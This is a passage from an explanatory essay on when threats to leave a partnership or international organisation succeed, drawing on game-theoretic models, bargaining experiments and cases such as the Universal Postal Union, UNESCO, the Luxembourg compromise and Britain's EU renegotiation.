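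It is hard to say how much these measures contributed to the treaty's success. The United States expected the benefits of cutting to far exceed the costs even if it acted largely alone, chemical companies developed substitutes, and from 1990 richer members paid into a fund that covered developing countries' costs. Members hardly ever had to use the trade restrictions against a country that held out, which could mean either that the threat worked or that it was unnecessary.

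### When partners can start again with someone else

A country that leaves a global treaty has no other global treaty to join, but employees and companies can often replace a partner they have lost. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2009), in *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, model a population in which either partner can end a relationship at any time. Both then meet new, randomly chosen partners who know nothing about what happened before.

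If everyone in this population cooperated with a new partner straight away, a cheat could take 5, leave, and take 5 from the next partner. It would earn more this way than by cooperating honestly, so the prospect of losing one partner would not restrain it. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara show that if everyone follows the same plan, new partners must go through a trust-building phase before they cooperate. A cheat who leaves then misses out on the gains from cooperation while it builds trust with someone new.

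The payoffs used above show how long the trust-building phase would have to be if only cheating ended partnerships. Suppose new partners earn 1 each per round during this phase and 3 afterwards. A cheater gains 2 once, then loses 2 in each round spent rebuilding trust with someone new. One round is never enough to deter cheating, because the loss equals the gain but comes later. With two rounds, the target cooperates if δ + δ² is at least 1, so δ must be about 0.62 or more. With three rounds, the threshold falls to about 0.54. Everyone who starts a new partnership earns less during this phase, including people who never meant to cheat.

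Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara also find a more efficient arrangement in which people follow different plans, and some cooperate earlier than they would if everyone behaved alike. Nosenzo and Tufano (2015) explain in *Entry or Exit?* that in related models, cooperators who find each other stay together, so the pool of unmatched people soon fills with free-riders. The unattractive prospect of returning to that pool acts as the deterrent.

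Information about the past can also help. In *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters*, a person can give a reference letter to a partner with whom they reached the cooperative phase. The holder's next partner cannot verify its contents, but in equilibrium merely having a letter shortens the trust-building phase.

### Experiments with an option to leave

People may cooperate more when they are free to leave because the threat of exit improves their behaviour, but the cooperation rate can also rise through sorting, as uncooperative pairs split up. Suppose 40 of 100 pairs cooperate. If 40 of the other 60 split up, the cooperation rate among the remaining pairs rises from 40 to 67 percent, even though nobody behaves any better.

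Whether an exit option appears to raise cooperation can depend on whether refusals are counted. In an early experiment, Hauk and Nagel (2000), in *Choice of Partners in Multiple Two-Person Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, had students in Barcelona play ten-round games with six partners at a time. In one version they had to play every round. In another, a round was played only if both partners agreed, and otherwise each got 0, which was better than the loss of 1 from mutual defection. People cooperated in 51 percent of their choices in the games played by agreement, compared with 36 percent when they had to play. But so many refused to play that cooperation made up only 25 percent of all choices. With three sessions of each version, neither difference was statistically reliable.

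In a third version, a game took place if even one partner wanted it, so Hauk and Nagel could see how people behaved in games they had tried to avoid. These unwilling players defected 81 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who had chosen to play. Refusals therefore kept many likely defectors out of the games, as sorting would predict. Some of the unwilling players may have been retaliating, though, since people often wanted to avoid partners who had already cheated them.

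Nosenzo and Tufano separated the two explanations more clearly by having people play only once. Each person in a pair received 20 tokens. A token was worth 3 points to its owner if kept, or 2 points to each partner if contributed to a joint account. Each person would earn 80 points if both contributed everything and 60 if both contributed nothing. In the entry version, people chose between the game and a safe 61 points before playing. In the exit version, they could withdraw after seeing each other's contributions, and if either did, both got 61 points.

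People who had to play contributed 22 percent of their tokens on average, as did those who chose to enter when they could have stayed out. When people could leave afterwards, contributions rose to 47 percent. The choice to enter did little to sort cooperative people from others, even when Nosenzo and Tufano raised the safe payment to 70 points and half the participants stayed out. Cooperative people were more optimistic about others but no more likely to enter.

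The 47 percent overstates how much cooperation people achieved, because it is based on contributions before anyone withdrew. At least one person withdrew in 76 percent of the pairs, usually the one who had contributed more. The exit option also protected generous contributors, who could cancel a deal with a selfish partner and get 61 points. Part of the increase may therefore have come from feeling safe rather than from fear that the other person would exit.

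In *At-Will Relationships*, Wilson and Wu (2016) tested the option to exit in lasting relationships, with 291 participants at the University of Pittsburgh. In each round, two partners chose whether to make a costly effort in a joint project. Each could see whether the project succeeded, but not what the other had done. On average, each earned $1.47 a round if both made the effort and $1.15 if neither did. If only one did, that partner earned $0.75 and the other earned $1.75. After each round there was an 80 percent chance that payments would continue.

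When leaving gave both partners the same payment, 62.6 percent of people cooperated in the first round, compared with 48.5 percent when nobody could leave. These figures include every pair, so the difference cannot be due to which pairs stayed together. The size of the payment, which ranged from $0.75 to $1.35 a round, did not significantly affect how often people cooperated while they were still together. Cooperation was higher than without an exit option even when leaving paid $0.75 and people hardly ever left. Wilson and Wu suggest that having the option may prompt people to think ahead.

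Larger payments for leaving did reduce how many partnerships survived. When leaving paid less than a dollar, partnerships were still intact in at least 94 percent of rounds two to five. Above a dollar, this fell to between 74 and 79 percent. By the fifth round, about half of all choices were still cooperative when the payment was below a dollar, compared with about 37 percent when it was above.

Unequal payments had a much larger effect. The table shows the last ten games of each session, when people had some experience:

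| Payments per round after a break | Cooperated in round 1 | Rounds 2 to 5 with the partnership intact |
|---|---|---|
| $1.25 each | 57.1% | 69.8% |
| $1.25 to the one who leaves, $0.75 to the other | 8.9% | 1.1% |
| $1.25 to the one who leaves, $1.35 to the other | 47.9% | 75.5% |
| $1.25 to the more cooperative partner, $0.75 to the other | 89.3% | 93.7% |

Rewarding the person who left ended almost every partnership immediately. Anyone who feared their partner might leave had good reason to leave first, and 88.9 percent of people left at the first opportunity. When the person left behind got slightly more, people were less willing to end a failing partnership and more likely to stay in it without making an effort.

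The last rule worked best because it treated the two sides differently. A cheat faced a poor outside option, which made exit a serious punishment, while a cheated partner could leave for $1.25 and so had little reason to tolerate more cheating. A single payment for both sides cannot do this, since raising it makes the threat of exit more credible but less painful to the target. Wilson and Wu ran only two sessions for each unequal rule, but the difference between 8.9 and 89.3 percent is too large to attribute to chance. Few real partnerships have a judge with an exact record of how much each side cooperated, as the computer had here.

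Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2017), in *Better stuck together or free to go?*, got a less favourable result from 316 participants in Jena, Germany. Pairs worked on a joint project over several rounds. In most versions, either person could switch to a solo project and come back later, and the pay for solo work varied between versions. Both partners were in the joint project in 98 percent of rounds when solo work paid worst, but in 30 percent when it paid best. Easier exit did not make the surviving joint projects more productive, and average earnings per round fell from 7.9 units when nobody could leave to 7.1 or 7.2 in the two versions with the best-paid solo work.

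In all but one version, people worked no harder after their partner had left and returned, and where solo work paid best, only 9 percent of exits led to a return. The main cause of wasteful exits was fear that the partner would leave. When they left, people underestimated the chance that their partner would stay by 20 to 29 percentage points. Most of them thought their partner had been working hard enough to make staying worthwhile, provided the partner stayed too.

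Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people who enter a joint project should limit their own freedom to leave, to reassure their partners. In the rule from the first section, this lowers *q*, the chance of leaving even if the target complies. But a general limit on leaving also lowers *p*, the chance of leaving if the target refuses, which weakens the threat. Wilson and Wu's best-performing rule avoids this because it makes leaving attractive only to someone whose partner has cooperated less.

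## Why can a believed threat still make the target dig in?

A target that believes a threat expects the threatener to leave if it refuses, so *p* is high in the rule (*p* − *q*) × *h* > *c* + *r*. But the steps that make a threat believable can also change the other terms. Suppose a target would lose 100 from a departure, and a blunt ultimatum raises its estimate of *p* from 0.6 to 0.9. If the ultimatum also convinces the target that the threatener is looking for a way out, it may raise *q*, the chance of trouble after compliance, from 0.1 to 0.4. The left side is then still 50, so the added credibility has not made compliance more likely. If the ultimatum also hurts the target's pride, refusal becomes more likely than before.

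### Why yielding can invite more demands

States usually direct compellent threats at much weaker opponents, yet these threats often fail. Sechser (2010) explains this in *Goliath's Curse* through the target's reputation. In his model, the threatener chooses how much to demand, and the target then yields or resists. Other states cannot see how much the target is willing to suffer, so they judge by what it does. If it yields, they may expect it to yield again and make demands of their own, so the target can lose more than it first gave up.

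In the compliance rule, demands from others who saw the target give in belong in *r*, while new demands from the same threatener belong in *q*. Suppose the left side of the rule is 50 and the target would lose 35 by complying. The target thinks there is a 60 percent chance that yielding will lead another partner to make the same demand, which adds an expected loss of 21. It refuses because the total, 56, is more than 50. If the threatener offered something worth 10 in return, the total would fall to 46 and the target would comply. A threatener that overlooked the 21 would compare 35 with 50 and wrongly expect its original demand to succeed.

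Sechser argues that military strength makes this mistake more likely. A strong state with no plans for a second demand may not realise how much the possibility worries a weak target, which could do little to stop one. His example is the crisis of 1939, when Finland refused Soviet demands for territory and bases, and the Soviet Union invaded.

Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* uses the same crisis to argue that strong threateners tend to demand more. Stalin conceded little of his original demand because he thought the Finns would not dare to stand up to Soviet power. A larger demand raises *c*, which can lead a target to refuse even if it has no concern for its reputation. A trivial demand would help to separate the two explanations, because a target that objected only to the size of the demand would agree, while one that feared for its reputation might still refuse.

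Sechser's *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (2018) tested the reputation argument on more than 200 coercive threats and found that states yielded more readily when they did not expect further challenges. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, summarises the finding that resistance was more likely when the threatener was nearby, had been aggressive towards the target before, or could project military power. They agree that fear of later demands probably explains this pattern, but the data cannot show what the targets were thinking.

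Resisting to protect a reputation can also be a mistake. A state with many possible challengers may use up its resources fighting the first and have none left for the others. Treisman (2004) modelled this problem and found that when fighting is costly, or when the stakes are either high or low, the state makes concessions in every equilibrium. He contrasts imperial Britain, which appeased some rivals successfully, with Spain under Philip IV, which tried to build a reputation for toughness and failed. A company with one large partner and few others watching has even less reason to resist for the sake of its reputation.

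### When a threat needs a promise beside it

Schelling held that every coercive threat needs a matching assurance, but the threatener does not always have to state it. In the original version of the Alder and Birch game, if Birch complies, Alder earns 60 by staying and only 20 by leaving, so Birch needs no promise that Alder will stay.

In *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, Kydd and McManus (2017) modelled when states need to combine a threat with a promise not to attack. Threats are useful in most disputes because there is usually a range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, and a threat can help a state get a better one. The promise matters only if war would break out without it. They identify two such situations: when both sides place too little value on compromises, perhaps because what they are fighting over is worth little once divided, and when power is shifting,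 so a side that gives way now may face a stronger opponent later.

The second situation arises easily in a partnership. Suppose Alder demands Birch's technical designs and would really leave if refused. With the designs, Alder could earn 70 alone, more than the 60 it would earn by staying. Birch can see that Alder would take the designs and leave. Birch would then be competing against its own technology and earn perhaps 5, compared with 10 if it refused and Alder left without the designs. Birch therefore refuses, although it fully believes the threat. If Alder signs a contract to pay 15 should it leave after receiving the designs, leaving is worth only 55, so it will stay. Birch then earns 40 by complying. Alder never has to pay the 15, and it earns 60 instead of the 20 it would earn by leaving without the designs.

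Cebul and colleagues describe a target that expects further demands whatever it does, so it keeps what it has for as long as it can. Unlike Sechser's target, it isn't resisting to discourage those demands. In the rule, *q* has risen almost to *p*. Power makes it easier for a state to carry out a threat, but also to make further demands. Cebul and colleagues think the target's expectation of such demands may explain why the United States, whose threats are easy to believe, so often fails to coerce weaker states.

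They tested this in 2018 by asking 1,028 Americans to advise their government in an imaginary crisis in which China demanded sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkaku Islands. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Each also read either that China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam or that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

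On a five-point scale, respondents rated the threat about 0.4 points more credible when China was superior, but rated its restraint after compliance about 0.2 points less credible. The first effect outweighed the second, so they were less willing to resist a stronger China. Cebul and colleagues suggest that extra power could make a threat less effective when the target already believes it, because the power would then mainly increase the fear of further demands. A record of keeping the Vietnam agreement made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist, without making the threat noticeably less credible.

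### Provocation and honour

Some targets resist because giving in would be humiliating, even if they expect no further demands. *Coercion and Provocation* (Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang, 2019) looked for this effect in a survey experiment with 1,761 Americans. All the respondents read about a dispute over American military operations in the East China Sea, and most also read about an incident. All were then asked how far the United States should go to assert its claims.

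| Incident in the scenario | Share willing to use military force |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| China shoots down an American plane and the pilot dies | 64% |
| A Chinese plane flies dangerously close and almost hits an American plane | 46% |
| A Chinese plane flies dangerously close and hits an American plane, and the American pilot dies | 58% |

The difference between 40 and 64 percent does not prove that pride was the cause, because a deliberate attack also made respondents think China's intentions were more aggressive, which is a good reason to resist. The two scenarios with dangerous flying test this more cleanly, because China behaves the same way in both and the planes collide or miss by luck. Respondents judged China's intentions and military strength to be much the same in both, yet support for force was 12 points higher after the collision. They were also more willing to accept economic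 losses, though the increases in their tolerance for military deaths and for the risk of war could have been due to chance.

In a fifth scenario, an American pilot died when his plane crashed in a storm. This did not increase support for standing firm, so a death in the area was not enough by itself. After the collision and the attack, respondents gave more weight to punishing China and honouring the dead pilot. These feelings increase *r* in the rule, because backing down has become more shameful.

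The experiment did not test threats to withdraw cooperation, which kill nobody. The closest comparison is the near miss, which involved pressure without injury. Support for force was only 6 points higher among people who read about the near miss than among those who read about no incident. But demands alone can cause outrage. Dafoe and colleagues cite the XYZ Affair of the 1790s, in which French agents demanded bribes from American diplomats and the American public responded with fury and support for a stronger military.

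Dafoe and colleagues conclude from their reading of history that coercion provokes more when it is public, explicit and disrespectful, and when no apology follows. This would give a threatener a reason to speak privately. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, cites work by Shuhei Kurizaki showing that states make private threats to avoid arousing the public in the target country. A private threat lacks the public commitment that can make a threat credible, but it lets the target comply without humiliation.

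### Resistance without an audience

A threat made in private can still cause some kinds of resentment. In *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966), the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that when someone threatens a freedom people think they have, they want to restore it. The forbidden option becomes more attractive, and they may choose it just because someone has tried to stop them. The effect should be stronger when the freedom matters more to them, and should not arise if they never thought they had it.

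In an early experiment, Brehm and his colleagues asked people to rate several music records and promised them one of their choice. The researchers then said one record had not arrived. People tended to rate the missing record more highly than before, although nobody had criticised them and they had no reputation to defend.

Reactance increases *c*, because the target places more value on the conduct it would have to give up. A manager who was thinking of dropping a project anyway may become attached to it after a partner demands its cancellation. Keeping the demand secret would not help, but offering several acceptable ways to meet it might, since the manager would still have a choice. Most of the evidence concerns individuals making small decisions, and a government or company may behave differently if the people who resent the demand have to persuade others who do not.

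### Does foreign pressure rally the public?

Leaders may find it harder to comply if foreign pressure rallies the public behind them, but studies disagree about how often this happens. *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries* (Grossman, Manekin and Margalit, 2018) examined Israeli opinion after the European Union decided in 2015 to label goods from Israeli settlements in the West Bank. The decision increased both hostility towards Europe and support for hardline policies. In a survey experiment, Israelis were likely to support concessions only if a key ally imposed a comprehensive boycott.

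In *Economic Sanctions and Public Opinion*, Frye (2019) ran survey experiments in Russia and found little sign that information about Western sanctions increased support for the government. This may be partly because many Russians already had strong views about the annexation of Crimea and the sanctions that followed, so the information was less likely to change them.

The leader's own words may matter more than the foreign pressure. Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, used two survey experiments and a quasi-experiment to study public opinion in China. They argue that the public does not rally automatically, and that leaders who draw attention to a foreign provocation face more disapproval if they then fail to act firmly. A leader who wants to comply can therefore keep *r* low by saying little about the threat, because denouncing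 it would make compliance harder.

### Does the threatener want safety or advantage?

A target's estimate of *q* depends on why it thinks the threatener is making the demand. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis compared two models of hostile behaviour. In the deterrence model, the other side wants to expand and will treat concessions as weakness, so the best response is to stand firm. In the spiral model, both sides mainly want to be safe, but each takes precautions that frighten the other. Standing firm then makes the conflict worse, because each side sees the other's reaction as proof of bad intentions.

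A threat to leave can start a spiral even when it is meant as a precaution. Suppose a company fears that its partner is about to exploit it and threatens to leave unless the partner accepts new limits. The partner knows it has no such plans, so it sees the demand as an attempt to get better terms. It refuses and starts preparing for a break, which the company takes as confirmation of its fear.

Whether the target complies can depend on whether it thinks the threatener is frightened or ambitious. Suppose *h* is 100, *p* is 0.7 and the target would lose 30 by complying. After compliance, a frightened threatener would cause further trouble 10 percent of the time, and an ambitious one 60 percent of the time. If the target thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the threatener is ambitious, *q* is 0.5 and the left side is 20, which is less than 30, so it refuses. If it thinks the chances are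 even, *q* falls to 0.35 and the left side rises to 35, so it complies.

Harsh words and preparations to leave would not help the target much in judging whether the threatener is frightened or ambitious, because either type might produce them. The target needs evidence that one type would be much more likely to produce than the other. Suppose the threatener once passed up an easy chance to pressure the target, and that a frightened threatener would do this 80 percent of the time and an ambitious one 20 percent of the time. If the target had been 80 percent sure that the threatener was ambitious, this evidence would lower its belief to 50 percent.

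A target can also check whether the threatener will accept a different solution that removes the harm it complains about but brings it no other benefit. Willingness to accept the same limits on its own conduct would be another good sign. But an ambitious threatener can imitate gestures that require little sacrifice, so the most informative concessions are those it would be unwilling to make. A frightened threatener may also find some of these concessions dangerous, so refusal does not prove ambition.

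### Two experiments on the means to threaten

Having the means to threaten can reduce cooperation even when both sides would gain from an agreement. Deutsch and Krauss (1960) studied this in *The Effect of Threat upon Interpersonal Bargaining*, using a game in which two players each ran an imaginary trucking company. Players earned 60 cents per trip, minus one cent for every second it took. The shortest route for both included a stretch of road wide enough for only one truck. A longer route was always open, but a player who took it lost at least 10 cents.

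The players could do well by taking turns on the short road, but in some pairs one or both players controlled a gate that could block the other's way. Each version had 16 pairs, and each pair made 20 trips without being able to talk.

| Who had a gate | Average joint earnings over 20 trips |
|---|---|
| Neither player | +$2.03 |
| One player | −$4.06 |
| Both players | −$8.75 |

When only one player had a gate, the other lost $2.87 on average. When both had gates, each lost more than $4, so giving the weaker player a gate left both worse off. Deutsch and Krauss thought that people saw yielding to a threat as a loss of face, which corresponds to *r*, and that the second gate gave the weaker player a way to fight back.

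Later researchers questioned whether the game showed the effects of threats, because a player who closed a gate was already blocking the other's truck, which made the threat hard to separate from the punishment. Shomer, Davis and Kelley (1966) separated the two and found that the ability to threaten did not have the same harmful effect, and that players could use threats to coordinate their moves. The money in the original game was also imaginary. Gallo (1966) found that players cooperated much more when they could keep real money, perhaps because competing out of pride now lost them some of it. The original results are therefore better evidence about easy, cheap obstruction than about a warning that one partner will leave a valuable arrangement.

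Fehr and Rockenbach (2003), in *Detrimental Effects of Sanctions on Human Altruism*, came closer to separating the threat from its use. An investor and a recipient each received 10 units of money. The investor could send some to the recipient, and the experimenters tripled that amount. The investor also stated how much the recipient should send back. In one version, the recipient was free to ignore this request. In another, the investor could choose in advance to impose a fine of 4 units if the recipient returned less than requested.

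Recipients returned about 41 percent of the tripled money when no fine was available, about 30 percent when the investor threatened the fine, and about 48 percent when the investor could have threatened it but chose not to. If recipients cared only about money, the threat should have helped, because a fine of 4 can make a selfish person return up to 4 units. But the threat reduced goodwill, especially when the investor used it to demand an unfairly large share. In the terms of the rule, returning money to someone who threatens you feels worse than returning it to someone who trusts you.

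The figure of 48 percent may overstate the goodwill earned by holding back a threat. Investors chose whether to threaten, and those who held back also sent more money, which may have made recipients more generous. In *When Punishment Fails*, Houser, Xiao and colleagues (2008) compared threats that investors chose with threats assigned at random, and recipients reacted in much the same way to both. Most returned nothing when the request was large relative to the fine, but when it was small they usually returned exactly what the investor had asked for. Resentment of the investor's intentions may therefore matter less than Fehr and Rockenbach supposed. A threat may instead lead people to stop thinking about what would be fair and consider whether complying is worth it.

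### How success today can weaken the next threat

Even a target that complies without resentment may then try to depend less on the threatener, which lowers *h* before the next threat. Suppose the target expects two more demands, each costing 40 to meet, and could build a replacement for the threatener's cooperation at a cost of 60. If having the replacement would lead the threatener to drop those demands, the target saves 80 by spending 60. A target that expected no more demands would not make this investment. A believable promise to make no more demands can therefore preserve the threatener's influence as well as secure compliance.

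This response is missing from models in which the target can only yield or refuse. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) presents a model of diplomacy that gives threatened states more choices. As Dafoe and colleagues summarise Trager's argument, even a private statement about a conflict of interest can convince a state that it cannot achieve its main aims within the existing relationship. It may then form new alliances or start preparing for a conflict.

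Trager also shows that a state with serious intentions may say nothing, even when speaking would have prevented a war. Similarly, a company that expects its partner to respond to a warning by copying its technology or hiring its staff might leave without making a demand that the partner would have accepted.

How quickly *h* falls depends on what the target has to replace. Replacing an ordinary component may take only a few phone calls, but replacing a specialised one may take years and still leave the buyer with something worse. A supplier of specialised components can therefore sometimes make several successful threats before its influence declines. Each successful threat also makes the replacement look like a better investment, and once the target has paid for it, a later apology may not bring the business back.

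### Would the target have refused anyway?

A target that refuses after a threat may have found the demand unacceptable from the start, so the refusal does not show that the threat caused it. According to Haun's *On death ground*, great powers got their way in just over half of their crises with weak states since the First World War. His book *Coercion, Survival, and War* attributes some of the failures to demands so severe that conceding them would endanger the target's survival. In those cases *c* was too high for even a more polite request to succeed.

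Firmer resistance can also make it look as if a threat hardened the target when it did not. Dafoe and colleagues point out that a state may always have been willing to fight for something but had no need to until someone challenged it. The threat then reveals the state's resolve without increasing it. When a relationship is already deteriorating, the same quarrel may produce both the threat and the tougher policy that follows.

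The clearest sign of hardening is that the target will concede less than it would have before the threat. If it had privately offered to meet 40 percent of a demand and cut the offer to 10 percent after the threat, with no other relevant news in between, that would be good evidence that the threat hardened it. If it offered nothing before or after, the threat failed, but there is no sign that it made matters worse. It would also help to know how the same target responded to a similar request made without a threat.

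Statistics from past disputes rarely include these private offers. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox* draws on more than 124,000 archival documents to catalogue the compellent mobilisations and verbal threats of American presidents since 1970. Costlier signals may help up to a point, but beyond it opponents are less likely to give in. The results also call into question theories that stress reputation and assurances. Costly signals may have provoked resistance, but presidents may also have saved them for opponents who had already ignored less costly ones. This selection effect would produce the same pattern even if no threat had ever hardened an opponent's position.

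The target's requests after it refuses can help show why it refused. If it would accept the same terms from a neutral mediator, it probably refused because yielding to a threat is humiliating. A request for guarantees suggests that it fears further demands, while a request for compensation suggests that it would lose too much by complying. These signs are not fully reliable, because a target that could easily comply may claim that its honour or its voters forbid it, hoping to get the demand reduced.

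## How often do threats to leave international organisations win reform?

A government that threatens to leave an international organisation is dealing with all the other members at once, which complicates the rule (*p* − *q*) × *h* > *c* + *r*. Everyone who stays shares the loss from the departure, *h*, but the cost of the concession, *c*, may fall on a few members who can block it. Some members may even gain from the departure, if the departing country has been delaying measures they want.

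*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 488 exits from international organisations between 1914 and 2022. It includes only bodies with a founding treaty, a secretariat and at least three member states, which leaves out informal groups such as the G7. In 101 cases the other members suspended a country, and the remaining 387 were voluntary withdrawals, or between three and four a year. Withdrawals have not become more common in recent decades, although the number of organisations has grown.

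About two-thirds of withdrawals were attempts to negotiate change, the same two political scientists report on Good Authority, a political science website. The rest had other motives. Canada left three organisations after an austerity budget in the early 2010s, and several countries left a Central European trade group because they were joining the European Union.

A government that wants reform usually argues, votes, makes private deals or holds back money before it threatens to leave. *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) describes exit as a form of brinkmanship that governments turn to when these methods, which Hirschman called voice, have failed. A country is more likely to withdraw if its preferences have moved away from those of the other members, so that it can no longer win votes. A country whose power is declining is also more likely to withdraw,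 because it expects to bargain from a weaker position if it waits.

A country with unusual preferences is poorly placed to win reform because it is asking for something most members do not want, which makes *c* high. A declining country is also poorly placed, because its departure will matter less each year and the other members may prefer to wait.

### Why most threats end without a departure

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate that governments do not carry out about 90 percent of their threats to withdraw. Vabulas put the figure at 80 percent in Khan's interview, *Dr. Felicity Vabulas on her book “Exit from International Organizations”* (2025). Neither figure measures how often threats succeed, because a government can stay without having won anything.

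Several African governments threatened to leave the International Criminal Court, which they accused of bias against Africans. Vabulas explains that most reversed course because of legal obstacles at home, a change of government or renewed talks with the court. Only the renewed talks could count as a success for the threat. Kenya stayed but remained hostile, and Burundi left in 2017.

Suppose governments make 100 threats to leave and carry out ten. If 30 of the other 90 threats win a concession and governments drop the remaining 60, the success rate is 30 percent. If only five win a concession, it is 5 percent. The number of departures is the same in both cases. A few of the ten departures may also lead to reform later, which neither rate counts.

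The share of threats that governments carry out also depends on what researchers count as a threat. A researcher who counts every minister's angry remark will find many more empty threats than one who counts only formal demands. *Between Crisis and Revival* (Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi, 2025), a study of regional organisations, found more than 120 threats and over 50 departures since 1945. If every departure had followed one of those threats, governments would have carried out around 40 percent of them, far more than 10 or 20 percent. Some countries probably left without threatening to first, so the true share is probably lower.

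### How selection distorts the record

Even an accurate success rate would describe only the threats that governments made and researchers could find. As with sanctions, threats seem less effective than they are if the members who are easiest to persuade give way before anyone threatens to leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas collected their cases mainly from news reports, so they probably also missed private warnings that worked. Some leaders threaten to leave mainly to please voters at home and may not care much whether the organisation changes.

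The record can also make threats look more effective than they are. A country that could not manage without an organisation will rarely threaten to leave it, so the recorded threats come disproportionately from countries with some leverage. Their results would be a poor guide for a small country that depends on the organisation. A government may also take credit for a reform that was coming anyway. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that after President Trump threatened in 2018 to leave NATO, other members moved faster towards the military spending they had promised in 2014. But many of them had been raising their budgets since Russia annexed Crimea, so the threat can explain only part of the increase.

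Comparing similar threats within one organisation avoids some of these problems. In 1959 several countries threatened to leave the International Whaling Commission over its catch quotas. The commission adjusted its policies, and Britain and Japan withdrew their threats. The Netherlands left, but returned in 1962 after further reforms. In 1982 the commission agreed to ban commercial whaling. Japan tried for decades to have the ban lifted, failed, and announced in 2018 that it would leave.

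Members can compromise on a quota by raising it a little, but it is harder to compromise on whether to have a ban. The membership had also changed by the time Japan left, and many of the remaining governments opposed whaling on principle. They stood to lose more by conceding than the members of 1959 did, and less if Japan left.

### Four threats compared

Four well-known disputes show how the demand, the outside option and the response fit together:

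| Dispute | Demand | Outside option | Concession | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and the Universal Postal Union, 2018–19 | Freedom to set its own charges for delivering small packages from abroad | Fair: separate deals with foreign postal services | Most of the demand, from July 2020 | The United States stayed |
| France and the European Community, 1965–66 | Farm funding without stronger central institutions, and a veto on important matters | Poor: French farmers needed the common market | No treaty change, but a veto in practice | France returned, and majority votes stayed rare for years |
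| United States and UNESCO, from 1983 | Smaller budgets, less politics and better management | Good: it could pay for similar work directly | Little before it left | The United States returned in 2003 |
| United Kingdom and the European Union, 2015–16 | Limits on benefits for migrants, and exemptions from closer union | Disputed | Weaker versions of most demands | Voters chose to leave, and the deal lapsed |

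The Universal Postal Union sets the rates that one country's postal service pays another for delivering its mail. The rates for packages from China were so low that sending a small item to an American customer could be cheaper from China than from within the United States. In October 2018 the American government gave a year's notice that it would leave, but said it would stay if it could set its own rates. The members met in Geneva shortly before the deadline. They voted down a proposal to let every country set its own rates immediately, then unanimously agreed to let the largest importers of mail do so from July 2020 and others follow gradually.

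The threat had the advantages of a deadline and a demand that members could meet by changing a schedule of charges. Once they did, the United States had little reason to leave, so *q* was low. Most of the cost fell on countries that sent a lot of packages, such as China, while other large importers stood to gain from the change. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas treat the case as a clear success. But the union had agreed in 2016 to raise the rates in stages, so the threat may have sped up a change that was already under way.

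In July 1965, after talks about paying for the common farm policy broke down, French ministers stopped attending European Community meetings, though France never formally threatened to leave. The Commission, the Community's executive, had tied the farm money to a plan to give itself and the European Parliament more power. President de Gaulle rejected this plan and also objected that other members would soon be able to outvote France on many subjects.

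France's absence blocked many decisions while France kept its membership and its access to the market. But de Gaulle could not easily go further. Farmers' leaders opposed the boycott, and in December 1965 he failed to win the presidential election in the first round. The other five members stayed united and refused to change the treaty. In January 1966 all six governments accepted the Luxembourg compromise, a text that recorded their disagreement. France maintained that when very important interests were at stake, talks had to continue until everyone agreed. The others did not accept this as a rule, but they seldom outvoted a member on such matters until the 1980s.

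The wording helped because each side could deny that it had given in. This kept *r* in the rule low for the other five members, who could say that the treaty was intact. It also gave de Gaulle something to show for seven months of absence. A demand for a written veto would probably have failed, since the five would have had to concede publicly.

The United States had more leverage in its dispute with UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, but won less. It paid a quarter of the agency's budget and could do without most of its services. In December 1983 the Reagan administration gave a year's notice of withdrawal, complaining of rising budgets, poor management and hostility to Western interests. No single vote could have met all these complaints, and many members supported the programmes the Americans disliked. The United States left at the end of 1984, and Britain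 followed a year later.

UNESCO reformed after the United States left. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that when the United States returned in 2003, it acknowledged that UNESCO had cut its budget and changed its hiring. They add that the Bush administration also wanted international support for its war on terror and the coming war in Iraq. Britain had rejoined in 1997, which suggests that UNESCO had satisfied at least one of its critics well before the Americans came back. The loss of American money probably helped bring about the reforms, but the American return is weak evidence of how much the departure achieved.

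When Britain renegotiated its membership of the European Union, Prime Minister David Cameron did not control whether it would leave, because he had promised a referendum. In November 2015, before the vote, he asked that migrants from other member states wait four years for benefits that top up low wages, and that Britain be exempt from the aim of "ever closer union". He also wanted safeguards for countries outside the euro and less regulation. In February 2016 the other leaders agreed to a temporary limit on benefits for new arrivals, and to versions of most of his other requests.

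Putting the decision to voters made the threat believable, because Cameron could not decide to stay on his own. But it also meant that a concession was worth making only if it changed the result of the vote, and few voters were likely to follow the details of a benefits brake. The gap between *p* and *q* was therefore small, while *c* was high because the other governments saw equal treatment of workers as a basic principle of the union. In June 2016, 51.9 percent of voters chose to leave, and the deal lapsed as its terms required.

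The other members also had to consider whether more countries would make similar demands. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) cites research on the European Union suggesting that accommodating a country that leaves makes further departures more likely. Concessions made before a country leaves raise the same concern. It was weaker in the postal dispute, where the new rule was open to every member that imported enough mail.

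Across the four cases, a better outside option did not bring a bigger concession. France had the worst alternative and won an informal veto that lasted for years, while the United States had the best one in its dispute with UNESCO and got almost nothing before it left. A good alternative made the threat to leave more credible, but the demand was no easier to meet. It mattered more whether the members could satisfy the demand in one decision, and whether doing so would keep the country in. Four famous disputes cannot show how often threats succeed, and each has other explanations, but they suggest that much of the outcome depends on factors other than the threatener's power or how badly it wants to leave.

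### What leaving costs the country that leaves

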